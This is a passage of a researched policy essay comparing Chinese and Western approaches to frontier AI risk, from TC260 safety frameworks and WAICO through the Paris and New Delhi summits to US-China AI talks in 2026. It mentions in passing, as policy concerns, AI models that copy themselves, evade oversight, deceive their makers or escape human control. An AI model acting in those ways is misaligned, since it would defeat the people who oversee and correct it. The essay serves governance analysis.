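He could not establish which threats were meant. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", none of which has much to do with frontier models. A later article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, came closer to Western concerns by calling for research into keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

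Many observers expected China to create a national institute that would test advanced models. Instead, in February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that fell short of a supervision system. AI Frontiers found later that year that the association had no dedicated staff or budget and mainly represented China in international discussions.

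The better evidence is in a series of technical documents from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards under the guidance of the internet regulator. TC260 released the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September, two months after the Shanghai Declaration. The committee described it as a way to implement Xi's initiative, so the declaration and the framework both derive from that initiative.

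*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version, released in September 2025, went much further into extreme dangers. It warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such sensitive material out of training data. It also called for people to keep the final decision over AI systems, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. These concerns are close to the two dangers that the Seoul ministers had described.

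The drafters also acknowledged that open-source models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. They find the remedy unsatisfying because it is little more than a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework was written mainly for a Chinese audience. Their reasons are that the first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months, that the committee released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event, and that Chinese diplomats took a different initiative, about spreading AI through the economy, to the UN the following week. The committee did publish an official English translation, so a sceptic could still dismiss the framework as diplomacy. But a mainly Chinese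 audience makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts believe than a declaration written for foreigners.

It isn't binding, however, and it covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which matter most. Until then, control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer did not expect this to change.

The third version came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control. On the following page, the framework calls AI development the "first priority" (第一要务).

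Chinese officials address frontier risk mostly in technical documents for domestic readers. The claim that China neglects the subject is therefore wrong in general, though it is true of the Shanghai Declaration.

### A comparison of 44 policy documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared the two countries' concerns more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models, and read them in the original languages. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people. Their results therefore show the two countries' concerns just before the Shanghai Declaration, without relying on it.

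The researchers read each document line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. They then graded how far the two countries agreed. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material matched, "moderate" meant some overlap with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
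|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Fragility in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

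The agreement on dangerous capabilities, the most relevant here, was uneven. Both sides mentioned chemical and biological weapons, the Americans more often, but they tended to approach the problem differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also included gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model might pass the Chinese test by refusing to print a recipe and still help an attacker in ways that the American approach would detect.

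On loss of control, Siddiqui and colleagues found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion in the United States. TC260 also added chemical and biological weapons to a safety standard in 2024 but removed them in a later draft. This suggests that Chinese experts had not settled the matter by the Shanghai conference, though the researchers do not explain the removal.

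The comparison has some weaknesses. American government agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages, so the study partly compares the Biden administration with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Two authors graded each case and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not formally measure how often they initially agreed. The grades are informed judgements, and another team might place a risk one row higher or lower.

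### Two reports from the same conference

Two American visitors to the Shanghai conference in July 2026 formed different impressions of Chinese safety policy. Both contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. He heard that AI companies treated safety as compliance, already found the rules burdensome, and gave little priority to the risk of losing control of AI. He concluded that Beijing was unlikely to respond to proposals about runaway AI, and more likely to respond to those about criminals and terrorists.

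Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution" in a single year. He thought that *anquan* was beginning to cover loss of control and weapons, and he was struck by the growing network of Chinese laboratories and institutes that evaluate advanced models. He also called Xi's conference remarks on safety groundbreaking. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi used those remarks to urge governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American institute that wants international limits on AI, and its memo collects only encouraging statements.

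Much of the disagreement between Graylin and Triolo comes from their focus on different groups. Graylin was describing regulators and companies, while Triolo paid most attention to safety researchers. Graylin noticed that concern about loss of control was growing in some safety institutions, and Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to other companies' models before release. A country can have an active community of safety researchers and regulators who mostly worry about something else.

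Conversations like these can show that well-placed people hold a view, or are at least willing to express it to an American, and can bring out complaints that nobody would put in an official document. They cannot show how common a view is, because neither man interviewed a representative sample, and readers cannot check anonymous remarks. Some speakers also had something to gain. Several told Graylin that American chip restrictions made AI less safe by leaving companies with less computing power for testing. This may be true, but Chinese companies would also want the chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

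Informants' knowledge can also be out of date. Company leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on exports of advanced models. Graylin could not tell whether the companies were unaware of this, the officials disagreed among themselves, or the limits were narrower than they sounded.

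Later evidence gives some support to both men. The regulator that polices online content guided the third TC260 framework, published two months after the conference, but the framework's warning about self-improving AI is hard to reconcile with a purely political idea of safety. Yet in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke judged that Beijing's more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart. That fear is also the clearest one in the Shanghai Declaration.

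Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese experts were more sceptical of a slowdown than opposed to it, and that some influential ones were increasingly worried about frontier risks. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that the article does not call for AI development to slow down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

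## What governments did afterwards

The Seoul ministers had less than nine months to prepare their proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's announcement that companies would set their own limits and governments would decide together where risks became severe.

As far as the public record shows, the governments missed their deadline. The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, does not mention thresholds. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but companies had no more public guidance on the summit governments' thresholds in February 2025 than in May 2024.

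Other Seoul promises fared better. Scientists published the full version of an international report on AI safety in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members were the EU and nine countries, including Kenya. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States has renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of the three names now includes the word "safety", but the work continues. In the Asia Society collection by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo described the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore as still building up their ability to evaluate frontier models in July 2026.

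Legislation came more slowly, even in Britain, which started the summits. Ritchie and colleagues, writing in 2025, found that the British government elected in July 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, as the EU already did, but had not yet done so.

### From Paris to New Delhi

In Paris, governments talked much less about extreme risks. The signatories of the summit statement listed six priorities, starting with wider access to AI to reduce digital divides. The second priority included safety, along with openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics. They also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and called for help to build capacity in developing countries. The statement does not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

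China signed the Paris summit statement, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused, ThePrint reported. Eight of the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration also signed, so this was not simply a Chinese-led majority against the two countries that had set up the first safety institutes. The two countries that refused gave different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his Paris speech to warn against excessive regulation. China accepted the statement's call for AI to be "human rights based", although the Shanghai Declaration does not mention human rights.

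A year later, all three governments endorsed the same text in New Delhi. Counts of the endorsers differ, apparently because some joined late. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, plus the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, puts the total at 91.

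The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. In a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", the endorsers favour "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The rest covers affordable access, skills, science, energy and economic growth, mostly through voluntary schemes that governments "take note" of. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

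The declaration also leaves out human rights and refers to "respecting national sovereignty". Critics have objected to both features in Chinese texts, but the US, the UK and the EU accepted them here. The Shanghai Declaration contains more about AI risks than this one does.

The Indian hosts needed wording that nearly ninety countries could accept, which probably explains much of the blandness of the New Delhi text, as it did with the American resolution at the UN. Governments that signed it could still do serious safety work elsewhere. But after Seoul, the summits' joint declarations no longer gave frontier risk a central place, and Western governments went along with the change.

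| Text | Who stood behind it | Frontier dangers | Open source | Capacity-building | "Human rights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or Britain | None named | "Open AI models" | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese Action Plan, July 2025 | The Shanghai conference, with no signatories | None named | Yes | Yes | No |
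| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and IFAD, including China, the US and Britain | None named | Open-source applications, "where appropriate" | Skills training, without the phrase | No |
| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | The Shanghai conference, with no signatories | Threats to critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | No |

### China's texts of 2025 and 2026

The organisers of WAIC published the first Chinese text in the table, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, on 26 July 2025. It includes both phrases missing from the Shanghai Declaration. The plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, and for leading AI countries to build infrastructure and joint laboratories with developing ones. WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* lists a separate open-source cooperation initiative as one of the conference's results.

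Only one of the plan's 13 points is mainly about safety. It covers risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats, but not frontier models. The plan also calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", a small reservation because each government could presumably decide for itself what was sensitive.

The White House had published its own plan, *Winning the Race*, three days earlier. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, found that the Americans mainly wanted to stay ahead and export their technology, though their plan also covered biosecurity and national security risks from frontier models. He thought the Chinese plan was a charm offensive aimed at the Global South, and expected Beijing to move AI standards into the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, leaving companies and civil society with little or no say. The Chinese plan's wording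 only partly supports this prediction, because its drafters also backed two standards organisations outside the UN, ISO and IEC, and stressed the role of industry.

Xi gave the keynote at WAIC 2026, his first in the conference's nine-year history. The conference's main text was Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, so the delegates from more than 100 countries and organisations did not have to sign it. Like the 2024 declaration, it is safest to treat as China's position.

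Four of the statement's 15 points concern safety, about the same share as in 2024, but their content has changed. The organisers replaced the narrow 2024 reference to human supervision with the aim of ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", the wording of Xi's original initiative. They also asked leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", fit large language models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. This is close to the special responsibility that governments gave frontier developers at Bletchley. In another point, the organisers called for AI agents to have clear limits on what they may decide and to leave a record of what they do.

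The document's main concern about frontier AI was harm to computer systems and the infrastructure that depends on them, such as banks and power grids. It did not mention biological or chemical weapons, models that deceive their makers, or severe-risk thresholds. It also did not propose that outsiders check whether companies had been prudent. China had moved towards the Seoul ministers' position but was still some way from it.

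On development, the organisers endorsed open source "in a responsible manner" and wanted governments to respect companies' choices, which leaves them free to keep their models closed. The organisers also asked governments to continue implementing China's UN resolution on capacity-building.

### WAICO and its members

On 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is meant to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

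SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. A council makes decisions and may admit countries as observers, and a secretariat carries out the council's decisions. The headquarters are in Shanghai.

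Lingua Sinica's *AI Governance Agreement* lists the 29 founders, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Serbia, and notes that no major Western economy joined. India and Nigeria are not on the list either. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later. This brought the total to 37.

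Of WAICO's 37 members, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. This is weak evidence of two separate camps because the UK government's list for Bletchley has only 28 countries, and the other 33 WAICO members did not attend. New Delhi is a fairer comparison because far more countries took part. According to the Indian embassy's list, 19 of the 37 endorsed the same declaration there as the United States and Britain.

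Kenya endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks, joined the network of safety institutes, signed in Paris and New Delhi, and then became a founding member of WAICO. Indonesia's record is similar, except that it did not join the network. Neither government seems to have thought it had to choose between the two agendas.

It is less clear what members will get. In his keynote Xi offered 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The training places come to seven or eight a year for each of roughly 130 developing countries. That would help a ministry with no AI specialists, but it falls far short of the "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" in the Shanghai Declaration.

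China has made larger promises outside WAICO. It agreed to support 20 digital infrastructure and transformation projects at a summit with African leaders in September 2024, two months after the Shanghai Declaration, according to Lingua Sinica. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a national plan, announced at WAIC 2026, that includes better access to computing power. Delivery of the promised projects and computing power would be a better test of the development agenda than the number of countries in WAICO.

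### Rival or partner of the UN

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. Graylin calls it the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject. Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI there, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

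Participants also made more than 1,500 written submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity-building first. The submissions were voluntary, so they may not represent wider opinion. Even so, the clearer division in Geneva was between governments and everyone else, which fits poorly with the idea that development is a Chinese cause and safety a Western one.

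Graylin sets out two views of how WAICO relates to this work. The first is that WAICO is a rival, which China set up in one of its own cities, without the major Western democracies, to shape standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. SESEC has a similar worry. Most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, so an organisation open to all could still end up spreading Chinese standards.

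On the second view, WAICO complements the UN, because its plans for training, data and computing power closely match what Guterres wants from the Global Fund. WAICO's founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The phrase is polite but falls short of an endorsement, and Xinhua, a state news agency, chose the quotation.

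Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO would do. He therefore recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO, for instance as observers or in technical work on evaluation standards. That seems sensible for now. SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and an observer would at least learn early whether it was becoming a training agency or a standards body.

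### Possible limits on exporting models

China's offer to developing countries depends heavily on models that they can download and adapt. In July 2026, however, Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on advanced models and semiconductor technology. According to Graylin's summary of the Reuters and Financial Times reports, officials had already met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including some not yet released.

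Controls of this kind would be awkward for a government that has spent years condemning American controls. A health ministry that had built its services on a Chinese model could be unable to get the next version. But a limit on the strongest models could also be a safety measure, and the reports, as Graylin relays them, do not make the motive clear.

Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, doubts there will be a blanket ban on open models. She expects Chinese regulators to forbid clear misuse and require testing and disclosure while leaving room for experiment. She also argues that openness, for Beijing, means sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as model weights. That kind of openness could continue under some export limits, although a developing country would find a course on AI less useful than the model itself. The Chinese texts would also allow such limits,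 since they refer to "non-sensitive" technology and "responsible" open source.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

China and the United States began formal talks on AI in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on them alongside trade consultations, shortly before Xi visited Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House on 24 September, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership.

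American officials were nevertheless negotiating about safeguards, as *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported at the time. Two days later, both governments announced a further dialogue in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. The Seoul ministers had wanted something similar in their statement, which China did not join.

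Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was more cautious on the same day. Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him as saying there had been talks at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each side can decide for itself which incidents to report.

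Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, a subject the Shanghai Declaration had left out. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major operations. An agreement limited to major operations would leave much of military AI uncovered.

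The talks have not eased the dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expected to meet once more in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
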